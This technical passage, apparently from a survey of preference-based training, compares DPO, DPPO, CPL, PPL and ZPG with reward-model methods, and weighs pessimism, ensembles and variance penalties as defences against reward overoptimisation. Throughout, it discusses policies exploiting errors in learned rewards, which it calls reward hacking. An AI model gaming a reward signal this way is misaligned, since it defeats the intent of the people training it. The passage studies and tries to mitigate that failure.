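DPO removes the separate reward network and, with it, the scoring of newly sampled responses. Training uses only the recorded pairs, so the policy doesn't have to generate responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that this step is usually slow when it is part of training.

DPO also removes the reinforcement learning loop and the value model, an extra network that PPO uses to estimate the expected score. Without such an estimate, updates based on raw scores can be very noisy. If almost every response to an easy prompt scores about 8, each update strongly raises the probability of the sampled response, even though only the small differences between scores are useful. Rafailov and colleagues show that β log Z(x) can be subtracted as a baseline, but it is hard to estimate. DPO doesn't need to estimate it because the term cancels within each pair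 of responses.

A method can train a policy without reinforcement learning and still use a reward model. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, RRHF, which uses a reward model to rank the responses the policy learns from.

DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Rafailov and colleagues give a version for rankings of several responses, based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the same assumption to longer lists. DPO also depends on the same finite set of preference pairs. Too few comparisons, a wrong model of how people choose, and wrong labels can therefore still cause errors.

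DPO also keeps the reference policy and β. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune another model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. Lambert points out that with DPO, the dataset and β determine how far the policy ends up from the reference. In reinforcement learning, developers can measure the KL divergence on new samples and adjust the penalty during training.

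### Why removing the score might prevent exploitation

DPO is most likely to avoid errors on responses unlike the preference data, because it doesn't optimise the policy against a fixed score. The implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, and training never samples an unfamiliar response, gives it a high score and reinforces it. The policy is also, by construction, already the best one for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, so there is no second stage in which further optimisation could exploit more of the reward's errors. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO with the more practical argument that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a bad one can greatly affect the resulting policy.

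In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimisation would appear in a policy trained directly on preferences, and they did not claim that DPO was immune to it.

The derivation of DPO also gives a reason to doubt that it avoids reward-model errors. If a reward model overrates a response, the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty will give the response too often. If DPO fitted an implicit reward with the same error, it would produce the same policy without the search. DPO can therefore avoid the error only if it generalises better than the reward model from the preference pairs to unfamiliar responses. Nothing in the loss guarantees this. The loss has no term for responses outside the data, but their probabilities still change in training because all responses depend on the same network weights and the probabilities must add up to 1.

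### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from a fine-tuned GPT-2-large and used the classifier to label all six pairs per opening, giving 150,000 pairs. They then did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying how far the policy could move from the reference, and measured true reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

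DPO achieved the highest true reward at every KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward. That version had no score errors to exploit, and its ideal policy would have the highest possible true reward at its KL divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of that optimum. The result is therefore good evidence that DPO optimises efficiently, but weak evidence that it avoids the errors of a learned score. The preference labels also always matched the classifier's scores, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrong labels.

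The second task used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones, and DPO's won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely next token. This was PPO's best setting. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's were much steadier. DPO's best result also beat best-of-n sampling with a learned reward, even though the researchers had hardly tuned β.

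The researchers also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to judge summaries. The volunteers chose DPO over PPO in 58% of 272 judgements, though two people who judged the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO in 54% of these comparisons when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but in only 47% when it asked just which summary covered the important points better. The researchers used the first wording for their main results because it matched people's choices better overall. But the wording changed which method won, so a four-point lead with GPT-4 as judge is not strong evidence.

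The DPO and PPO policies then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO, even though PPO had also used extra Reddit posts without preference labels. This suggests that DPO handles unfamiliar prompts at least as well as PPO. However, testing two finished policies on new prompts provides little evidence about exploitation, in which unfamiliar responses become common as optimisation continues.

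For the third task, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each of which ends with a preferred and a rejected response. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the test data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses, and it did about as well as or better than using a reward model to pick the best of 128 samples. The researchers compared DPO with PPO only indirectly, using best-of-128 as a rough substitute, because the publicly available PPO-trained model they tried did not beat the base Pythia model with any prompt or temperature they tested.

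GPT-4 could also be wrong when judging these conversations. One prompt asked for 7 plus 2, and the dataset's preferred response was 11. The DPO model correctly answered nine, then added a rambling explanation of an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the response of 11 and described it as accurate.

During training on the conversations, DPO's win rate peaked fairly quickly and then declined slightly, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found clear overoptimisation in DPO on the same Reddit summarisation task, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example in which a policy minimises the DPO loss but puts 90% of its probability on a response that the reference policy never gives.

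## Training a control policy on preferences without a reward model

A language model's text changes only when the model adds a token, but a robot's surroundings also change by chance, and its actions matter over hundreds of steps. DPO's formula for the best policy does not apply to such tasks in general. Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), which An and colleagues developed at about the same time as DPO, doesn't need the formula. It trains the policy to act more like the recordings people preferred than like the ones they rejected.

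The policy learns offline, entirely from recordings, most of which have no labels. People compare 100 to 500 pairs of segments, and each segment lists the robot's state and action over 100 steps.

### Why predict preferences instead of rewards

An annotator who compares two segments gives a single label. A reward model has to spread that label over 200 steps, and the data contain no per-step rewards to check the result against. The model therefore relies on an assumption about how people combine the steps, usually that they add up rewards. An and colleagues argue that predicting the preference itself is more straightforward, because the labels are exactly what the model has to predict.

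This is a good reason to distrust per-step rewards, but developers could also relax the assumption. *Preference Transformer* (2023), the main method that An and colleagues compare with DPPO, learns a reward that can depend on earlier steps as well as the current one. Simpler reward models led to much worse policies with human labels than with labels generated by a program, whereas Preference Transformer did well with both.

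### Scoring a policy against recorded behaviour

DPPO first measures how far a policy is from a segment. For a segment ξ with states s₀, …, s_k and actions a₀, …, a_k, the distance is

d(π, ξ) = (1/(k + 1)) Σ_t E[‖ã_t − a_t‖]

where ã_t is an action that the policy would take in the recorded state s_t. If an action is a single motor command, the recording has 0.8 and the policy would choose 0.3, that step contributes a distance of 0.5. The average over all steps is the policy's distance from the segment.

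Let d⁺ be the distance from the preferred segment and d⁻ the distance from the rejected one. The policy's score on the pair is

s = log(exp(−d⁺) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻))) = log σ(d⁻ − d⁺)

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with distances in place of rewards. A policy at a distance of 0.5 from the preferred segment and 1.5 from the rejected one scores log σ(1), or −0.31. If both distances grow by 1, the score is still −0.31, even though the policy now behaves much less like the preferred segment.

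When the two distances are far apart, the larger exponential dominates the sum, which gives

s ≈ −d⁺ + min(d⁺, d⁻) = −max(0, d⁺ − d⁻)

An and colleagues omit the minus sign from this approximation, but the score is the logarithm of a number below 1, so it can't be positive. The score approaches its maximum of zero when the policy is much closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one, even if it is far from both.

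To discourage drift away from both segments, An and colleagues multiply the distance from the rejected segment by a constant λ between 0 and 1:

s_λ = log σ(λd⁻ − d⁺)

With λ at 0.5, the policy in the example scores log σ(0.25), or −0.58, and the score falls to −0.83 when both distances grow by 1. A smaller λ gives more weight to imitating the preferred segment and less to avoiding the rejected one, which would have no effect at λ = 0.

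### The learned stage that remains

A few hundred labelled pairs cover only a small part of the recordings. To use the rest, An and colleagues train a preference predictor on the human labels. The predictor is a transformer that produces a vector for each step and combines the vectors into a judgement about the whole segment, so it doesn't need to assign rewards to individual steps. The predictor then labels pairs of unlabelled segments, and the policy trains on these pairs. DPPO rounds each prediction to 0 or 1, so a pair with a predicted preference of 51% counts as much as one with 99%.

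DPPO therefore still has a learned stage, and errors in it can reach the policy. Suppose the predictor overrates segments in which a hopping robot keeps its balance without moving forward. It will label some pairs wrongly, and the policy will learn to stand still more often. But unlike in RLHF, the policy can't search for behaviours that the predictor overrates, because training compares only recorded segments, and their labels don't depend on what the policy does. Further training may fit the wrong labels more closely, but it does not add new ones.

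This protection is limited because a trained policy will sometimes reach states that the recordings don't cover, and the training score doesn't directly constrain its actions there.

The predictor can also be erratic. An and colleagues found that its preference could change sharply between two segments that were almost identical. They therefore add a smoothness penalty to its cross-entropy loss,

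ν E[(P(ξ preferred to ξ′) − 0.5)²]

where ξ′ comes from the same recording as ξ but starts slightly earlier or later. The shift has a standard deviation of 20 steps, so two 100-step segments typically share more than 80 steps. A person could hardly tell them apart, and the penalty pushes the predictor towards indifference. With ν at 1, a prediction of 0.9 for such a pair costs 0.16 and a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.01.

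### Results on simulated robots

An and colleagues tested DPPO on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot behaviour. Six datasets come from simulated robots that must run, hop or walk forward. Two come from a robotic hand that manipulates a pen, and two from a robot arm that must complete several kitchen tasks in order, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The baselines learn a reward with Preference Transformer and then train a policy with IQL or CQL, two offline reinforcement learning algorithms that estimate how much reward will follow each action (value learning). An and colleagues also ran IQL and CQL with the true reward.

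| Average score | DPPO | Learned reward, IQL | Learned reward, CQL | True reward, IQL | True reward, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Robotic hand | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Kitchen | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 | 11.8 |

On this scale a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, and each result averages five training runs with different random seeds.

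One of the learned-reward baselines beat DPPO on three of the six locomotion datasets, though by less than two points each time. The hopping robot's two datasets account for about four-fifths of DPPO's locomotion lead over IQL with a learned reward. On one of them, the baseline trained on 200 labels produced a robot that stood still. An and colleagues give keeping balance and not falling as an example of what annotators looked for in this robot, so the learned reward may have put too much weight on balance.

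The hopper baseline may also have been unusually weak. Its scores varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 26 and 32 points. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher scores for Preference Transformer with IQL on the two hopper datasets, 78.9 and 86.7 compared with 59.7 and 67.8 in An and colleagues' runs. On the three datasets where both papers use the same number of human labels, DPPO averages 96. Preference Transformer averages 79 in An and colleagues' runs and 92 in Hejna and colleagues' figures, which would reduce DPPO's lead from 17 points to 4.

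### Where the gains come from

DPPO drops both the reward model and value learning, so its lead could come from either change. On the robotic hand, replacing the learned reward with the true one raised IQL's average by less than 5 points, while DPPO scored 28 points higher than IQL did with the learned reward. Errors in the reward can therefore explain only a small part of that gap. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly on the hand because each action has 24 dimensions, compared with 3 to 9 in the other tasks. On locomotion, the true reward raised IQL's average by 15 points, so reward errors probably mattered more there.

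Another baseline avoided value learning but kept the learned reward, using it to rank the recordings and then imitating the best tenth. It averaged only 28.4 on the hand, so avoiding value learning isn't enough by itself, although discarding nine-tenths of the recordings may also have hurt this baseline. In the kitchen it averaged 47.2 and beat DPPO on one of the two datasets, 53.4 to 49.4, even though An and colleagues write that DPPO outperforms it on all tasks.

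Part of DPPO's advantage comes from the smoothness penalty, which also works with a reward model. When An and colleagues added it to the baseline with IQL, the average on the kitchen tasks rose from 44.1 to 49.4, removing most of DPPO's 7-point lead. The average on the hand tasks rose only from 48.0 to 51.8.

The results also don't show that summed rewards fit human choices poorly. An and colleagues repeated the experiments with labels from a program that always chose the segment with the higher total reward. Total reward fully determines these labels, but DPPO still had the highest average. Summed rewards may still fit human choices poorly, but that can't be the only reason DPPO did better.

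### A small test on language

An and colleagues also used DPPO to fine-tune OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a smaller model on 161,000 human comparisons and used it as the preference predictor for DPPO and as the reward model for PPO. Three crowd workers compared each tuned model's response with the original model's on 300 prompts, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The DPPO model beat the original in 69.7% of comparisons, and the PPO model did so in 66.7%.

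With samples of this size, a difference of 3 percentage points could be due to chance, so the test shows that DPPO can work on text but not that it works better than PPO. DPPO also lost its main protection in this test, because it compared responses sampled from the policy in training instead of recorded segments. The predictor chose between the two responses, so the policy could exploit the predictor's errors. The KL penalty used in ordinary RLHF replaced λ.

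### Judging behaviour by regret

DPPO makes no assumptions about how people value single steps. Hejna and colleagues proposed Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which replaces summed reward with regret, a measure of how much worse an action is than the best one available.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each segment half of the time. But after the first segment the robot can still reach the goal with a total reward of −5, while after the second the best total it can achieve is −9. The regrets are 0 and 4, and a logistic model based on regret predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

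In experiments with human comparisons, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains why using the wrong preference model may do less harm than expected. If people choose by regret but developers assume summed reward, the network learns something close to negated regret, and the developers treat it as a reward. Using exact negated regret as the reward leads to the same best policies as the true reward, but a network learns only an approximation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that summed reward also remains attractive because it is simpler to fit.

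To turn regret into a training loss, let V\*(s) be the reward that the robot can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible, and let Q\*(s, a) be the same quantity if it must take action a first. The difference A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the negated regret of the action, also called its advantage. Hejna and colleagues assume that the best policy maximises reward plus α times its entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. For this objective,

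π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / α)

and therefore

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

The normalising term that cancels in DPO would not cancel in the same way here, because two robot segments usually pass through different states, but regret already subtracts V\* for each state. The loss needs only the policy's log-probabilities for the recorded actions:

loss = −log σ(α Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − α Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁻|s_t⁻))

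Here γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case in which every segment has one step and both segments start from the same state.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited preferences and people choose by regret. With limited data, CPL still learns a policy that is best for some reward function, but this may not be the reward that people have in mind. Many policies can also fit the data equally well, including some that give a high probability to actions that never appear in it. To reduce this problem, Hejna and colleagues apply DPPO's constant λ to the rejected segment's sum so that the loss favours recorded actions.

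The experiments on contrastive preference learning (CPL) used six simulated manipulation tasks, with preferences computed from an expert policy's estimates of regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward from the same preferences and then applies implicit Q-learning (IQL). When policies observed the robot's state directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had about a fifth of the parameters. Because the preferences were generated from regret, the experiments do not test whether human preferences follow the regret model.

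CPL's results were less consistent with human labels. Hejna and colleagues added a preference predictor like DPPO's because they had only 100 or 500 labels per dataset. CPL then scored 109.1 on the better hopper recordings, compared with Preference Transformer's 86.7, but only 48.3 on the mixed-quality walker recordings, compared with 76.6. They suggest that the walker labels don't follow the regret model closely, since one person produced them using a rule planned in advance. An and colleagues took their walker labels from the same source, so their walker results are also weak evidence about how people judge movement spontaneously.

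### Which policy produced the recording

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that CPL ignores which policy produced the recorded segments. CPL evaluates each action as if the robot would act perfectly afterwards. But a clumsy policy may have produced the segment, and a sound action may have led to a poor result because of what that policy did next.

In one example, a weak policy does better by going to one state, while the best policy does better by going to another. Preferences between recordings of the policies' behaviour then conflict. A learner that assumes the best policy produced every recording will attribute the conflict to chance in the environment and may learn to prefer the wrong state.

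Their method, PPL, replaces Q\* in the regret formula with the value that the recording's own policy would go on to achieve. If π is that policy, the negated regret becomes

α (log π\*(a|s) − D(π ‖ π\*; s, a))

where D is the discounted sum of the KL divergences between π and the best policy over the states that π would visit next. A preferred segment therefore pulls the trained policy towards the policy that produced it, and a rejected segment pushes it away.

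Cho and colleagues tested the methods on the same six manipulation tasks as Hejna and colleagues, using recordings from either one policy or a mixture of two policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. When they compared every segment with every other, CPL's average success rate was 51% with one source policy and 34% with the mixture. P-IQL, which learns a reward, achieved 63% and 52%, and PPL achieved 68% and 57%. Across the 24 combinations of task and dataset in the full experiment, P-IQL beat CPL in 23, and PPL beat P-IQL in 14.

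This nearly reverses Hejna and colleagues' ranking of CPL and P-IQL. Both teams used synthetic regret labels, but Cho and colleagues skipped a step that makes regret estimates more accurate, and they acknowledge that their labels may be noisier. The ranking of direct and reward-based methods may therefore depend on fairly small choices in how researchers produce the labels. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still builds on CPL and repeats the argument against summed reward.

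PPL also requires the identity of the policy that produced each segment, which a comparison doesn't include. When this was unknown, Cho and colleagues assumed a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This worked almost as well as using the actual policy when the segments came from one source policy, but much worse with the mixture, where this information matters most.

### Comparing nearby policies

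DPPO, CPL and PPL, at least in their offline forms, learn from a fixed set of recordings. ZPG, the method Zhang and Ying (2024) present in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, instead collects new comparisons at every training step and uses them only to decide how to change the current policy.

1. Add a small random change, μv, to the policy's parameters θ, where v is a direction of length 1 and μ is the size of the change.
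2. Run the original and the changed policy N times each, and pair up the runs.
3. Ask M people which run in each pair is better, and let p be the share who choose the changed policy's run.
4. Convert each p into a difference in reward with the inverse of the logistic function, log(p/(1 − p)), and average the differences over the N pairs.
5. Move θ along v in proportion to the average, or the opposite way if the average is negative.

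Unanimous votes would imply an infinite difference, so Zhang and Ying keep p slightly away from 0 and 1. Averaged over many random directions, the steps follow the gradient of the policy's true value. The method works in environments with chance events and with any known formula that links differences in reward to choices, not just Bradley–Terry.

ZPG leaves an optimiser little to exploit because it discards each score after the step that produced it. If one step happens to favour a bad behaviour, people will see that behaviour in the next round and can vote against it. New comparisons also cover the policy's behaviour as it changes, though they can't correct a mistake that all the annotators share.

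The cost in human judgements is severe. Zhang and Ying prove that after T steps the expected squared gradient is at most of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where H is the number of actions in a run and d the number of parameters. A small gradient means that the policy is close to a point where small changes no longer help, though a better policy may exist elsewhere. Even with 1,000 parameters, d² is a million, so ignoring constants, the second term falls below 1 only when M exceeds a trillion. This is an upper bound and practice may be far kinder, but every one of the T steps requires N × M fresh judgements. DPPO needed at most 500 in total for each task.

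ZPG also needs the right formula for converting votes into rewards. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes this requirement by using only the majority's choice between the two policies, which determines the direction of the step but not its size.

But a majority vote can pick the worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 10 in 40% of its runs and 0 in the rest. The second policy earns four times as much on average, but people who reliably choose the better run will prefer the first policy's run 60% of the time. Zhang and Ying therefore have annotators compare batches of runs. In batches of five, the second policy has the higher average 92% of the time. They acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch accurately. A program supplied the preferences in their experiments, and they present the results as a proof of concept.

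## Keeping the learned score and allowing for its uncertainty

Direct methods spare developers from fitting a reward model, but also leave them without one to examine before they train a policy. Developers can check a reward model on new comparisons, or reword a response and see whether its score changes, as Zang and colleagues did with 26 models. They can also train several reward models on the same data and see where the models disagree. Developers can test the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy too, but only after the policy has learned any errors in that reward.

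A separate score also lets developers mark down responses whose scores they doubt. They can do this for any response the policy samples during training, even one unlike anything in the preference data. The DPO loss has no terms for such responses. This is the best argument for repairing the score instead of removing it, but it depends on whether developers can tell which scores to doubt.

### Choosing by a lower bound

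Pessimism means lowering a score where the data leave it uncertain. Suppose a reward model's estimate for one response is 2.0, with a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) of 1.5. Its estimate for another is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Subtracting one standard error from each gives 0.5 and 1.3, so a pessimistic optimiser picks the second response even though the first has the higher estimate.

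Developers usually know that very good responses are rare, so error probably accounts for much of a high but uncertain estimate. If the errors are normal and true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, as in the selection example, the expected true reward is 0.6 for the first response and 1.4 for the second, and the second is better with a probability of 83%. With the same errors but no other knowledge about the responses, the first would be better with a probability of 63%.

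*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that training can work with pessimism and fail without it. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). For a language model, the features φ would be the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The plain method finds the weights θ that make the recorded preferences most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and picks the responses with the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic method takes a set of plausible weights, scores each policy using the weights in that set least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the highest score.

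Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the plain method falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. The pessimistic method's shortfall is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by √n. The plain method can go wrong when a response appears in only one comparison. If the response's true reward is 1 below its rival's, it still wins 27% of the time. When it wins, maximum likelihood places it as far above the rival as the model allows, and more comparisons of other responses don't correct this.

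The reason pessimism helps takes only one line. Let J(π) be a policy's true value, and suppose that every estimated value is within w(π) of the truth. If π̂ is the policy with the highest lower bound and π\* is the best policy, then

J(π̂) ≥ lower bound for π̂ ≥ lower bound for π\* ≥ J(π\*) − 2w(π\*)

The shortfall therefore depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy. Even if thousands of bad policies have very uncertain values, a chance overestimate cannot cause any of them to be selected. The plain method, by contrast, needs accurate estimates for all of them.

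The data must cover the policy developers hope to find. If annotators never compared anything like the best responses, w(π\*) is large and the guarantee is weak. Zhu and colleagues note that the same bound holds with any other policy in place of π\*, so a pessimistic method should do at least about as well as the best policy the data cover. The proof also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't protect against labels that are all wrong in the same direction.

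The theoretical bounds are also very wide. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, the formula for the size of the plausible set contains a factor of about 150. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the multiplier on a response's uncertainty is about 30, even if the formula's unspecified constant is only 1. A penalty of that size would outweigh the rewards. In practice, developers set the penalty's strength by experiment.

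Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a full neural network. They suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original model serves as a rough substitute. But in Gao and colleagues' experiment, such a penalty had only the same effect on the gold score as early stopping would have had.

### Estimating how wrong a score might be

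The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure the variance of their scores for a response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that ensembles take extra memory and computation, even when developers train only a small set of added weights for each member. It proposes looking for an estimate that works with any trained reward model.

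The theory of Zhu and colleagues points to a cheaper method, which needs only one network and a record of the features that people's comparisons have covered. For n comparisons, the record is the matrix

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′))(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′))ᵀ

where yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the two responses in comparison i. The uncertainty of a response is then proportional to

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(x, y) − v)‖

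Here λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible, and v is a reference point, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data for v. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the responses differ only in length, and in one they differ only in whether they cite a source. If we ignore λ, a difference in citation then counts as ten times as uncertain as an equal difference in length.

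Last-layer methods of this kind work only if the network represents unfamiliar responses differently from familiar ones. If a flawed response has nearly the same final-layer features as a good one, it gets nearly the same score and the same low uncertainty.

A third approach is to train the reward model to output a distribution instead of a single number. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) does this for recorded robot behaviour, where people may have compared some recordings often and others hardly at all. The method treats each comparison as a vote and describes a recording's chance of beating an average one by a Beta distribution, which narrows as votes come in. Suppose one recording won all three of its comparisons and another won 60 of 80. If every chance of winning is equally likely at the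 start, the estimates are 80% and 74%, with standard deviations of 16 and 5 percentage points. Subtracting one standard deviation from each puts the second recording ahead, by 70% to 64%. A neural network extends these estimates to the whole dataset, and the reward model uses them as a prior when learning its distributions.

### What ensembles achieved

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels and combined their scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.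 The table applies these rules to two invented responses, with a multiple of 0.5.

| | Five scores | Mean | Worst member | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

One member overrates response A enough to put it first under the mean, but both pessimistic rules prefer B. The worst-member rule has no setting to tune, and it prevents an overestimate whenever at least one member does not overrate the response. The variance rule depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, but Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable multiples of the variance worked well.

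With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Neither pessimistic rule led to any overoptimisation, even with 12,500 samples per prompt, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. The pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Disagreement within the ensembles also shows that the policy exploited individual members. With noisy labels, training on the mean score increased the variance between members about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty.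 Ensembles of four or five members worked about equally well, and clearly better than ensembles of three.

These are strong results, but the policy had only 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used reward models with 44 million. The five ensemble members were also very similar, because they started from the same pretrained model, were trained on the same labels, and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. Any error that comes from the pretrained model or from a consistent bias in the labels is likely to appear in all five.

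Suppose each ensemble member's score contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and an error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.5. The members then disagree by about 0.5, although a typical score is wrong by about 1.1. Adding members averages out their individual errors but not the shared one, and when the shared error raises a response's score, even the lowest score in the ensemble is inflated almost as much as the rest. Agreement between the members therefore does not prove that a score is right. According to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and others that Banerjee and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

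### Penalising variance and avoiding the worst cases

More recent methods use uncertainty in other parts of training. Instead of lowering the score, Banerjee and colleagues make it more expensive for the policy to move towards uncertain responses. They weight the KL term by the variance σ² of each score and maximise the average of

r̂(x, y) − σ²(x, y) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where r̂ is the estimated reward. In the example with standard errors of 1.5 and 0.2, making a response ten times as likely costs 5.2 for the first response and 0.09 for the second. An ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 would cost 2.3 for either. In their simulation with three options, the chance of ending up worse than random choice fell from 39% to 0.15%.

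They then trained 80 policies with each method for seven combinations of language model and reward source. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, 29% of the ordinary policies did worse than the reference policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The variance-aware method also lowered this share in the other six combinations, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It made training more consistent without significantly changing average reward in any of the seven.

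The benefit may come partly from a stronger penalty. In the six other combinations, a large language model gave each response a range of plausible scores, usually on a 100-point scale, and the researchers calculated the variance from the width of the range. A range of 20 points implies a variance of 33. Under the objective as written, such a response would face a penalty 33 times as strong as in ordinary training, which would keep any policy closer to the reference. A comparison with ordinary PPO under an equally strong penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from the penalty alone. The researchers also defined the true reward in these six tests as the midpoint of the range, so the errors average zero and their size is known exactly, neither of which is true of real reward models.

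Xu and colleagues use their reward distributions to train a policy that avoids bad outcomes. They maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If a policy receives a reward of 10 in 90% of runs and −50 in the rest, its mean is 4 but its CVaR at 10% is −50. A policy that always receives 3 has a lower mean but a much higher CVaR.

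The experiments used three simulated mazes and two robot navigation tasks, each with a risky region where random noise disturbs movement. The baselines included CPL, the direct method based on regret. The new method had the best average over the worst tenth of runs on all five tasks, but the best overall average on only one. CPL had the best overall average on two. On the swimming robot, CPL averaged −2,498 overall and the new method averaged −2,913, the lowest of the seven methods tested. Over the worst tenth of runs, CPL averaged −3,981 and the new method −3,498. The maze results varied a great deal between the four training runs, so the differences there are less certain.

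The experiments don't separate the effect of errors in the reward from the effect of risk in the environment. The risky regions make the outcome of an action unpredictable, so a policy that maximises CVaR would have a reason to avoid them even if it knew the true reward. The recordings from these regions are also more varied, so each appears in fewer comparisons. The results therefore show only that cautious training avoids danger when danger and scarce data coincide. Both parts of the method still seem to matter. On the four-legged robot, the policy spent an average of 22 steps in the risky region, compared with 44 when the researchers replaced the learned prior with a uniform one and 53 when they maximised the mean instead of CVaR.

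*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports the largest reduction in reward hacking incidents, up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, but in simple grid worlds with simulated annotators. The method also kept safety violations near zero when the author added 10% to 30% random noise to the annotations. It rests on an explicit assumption that the expected gap between learned and true reward never exceeds some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Random noise suits this assumption because it makes annotators disagree, but a mistake they all share does not cause disagreement.

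### Adding pessimism to a direct loss

Pessimism doesn't require reinforcement learning. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective with r(x, y) − u(x, y) in place of the reward, where u is the uncertainty of the response. The same steps as in the derivation of DPO then give

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + u(x, y) + β log Z(x)

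The last term cancels as before, and the loss for a pair becomes

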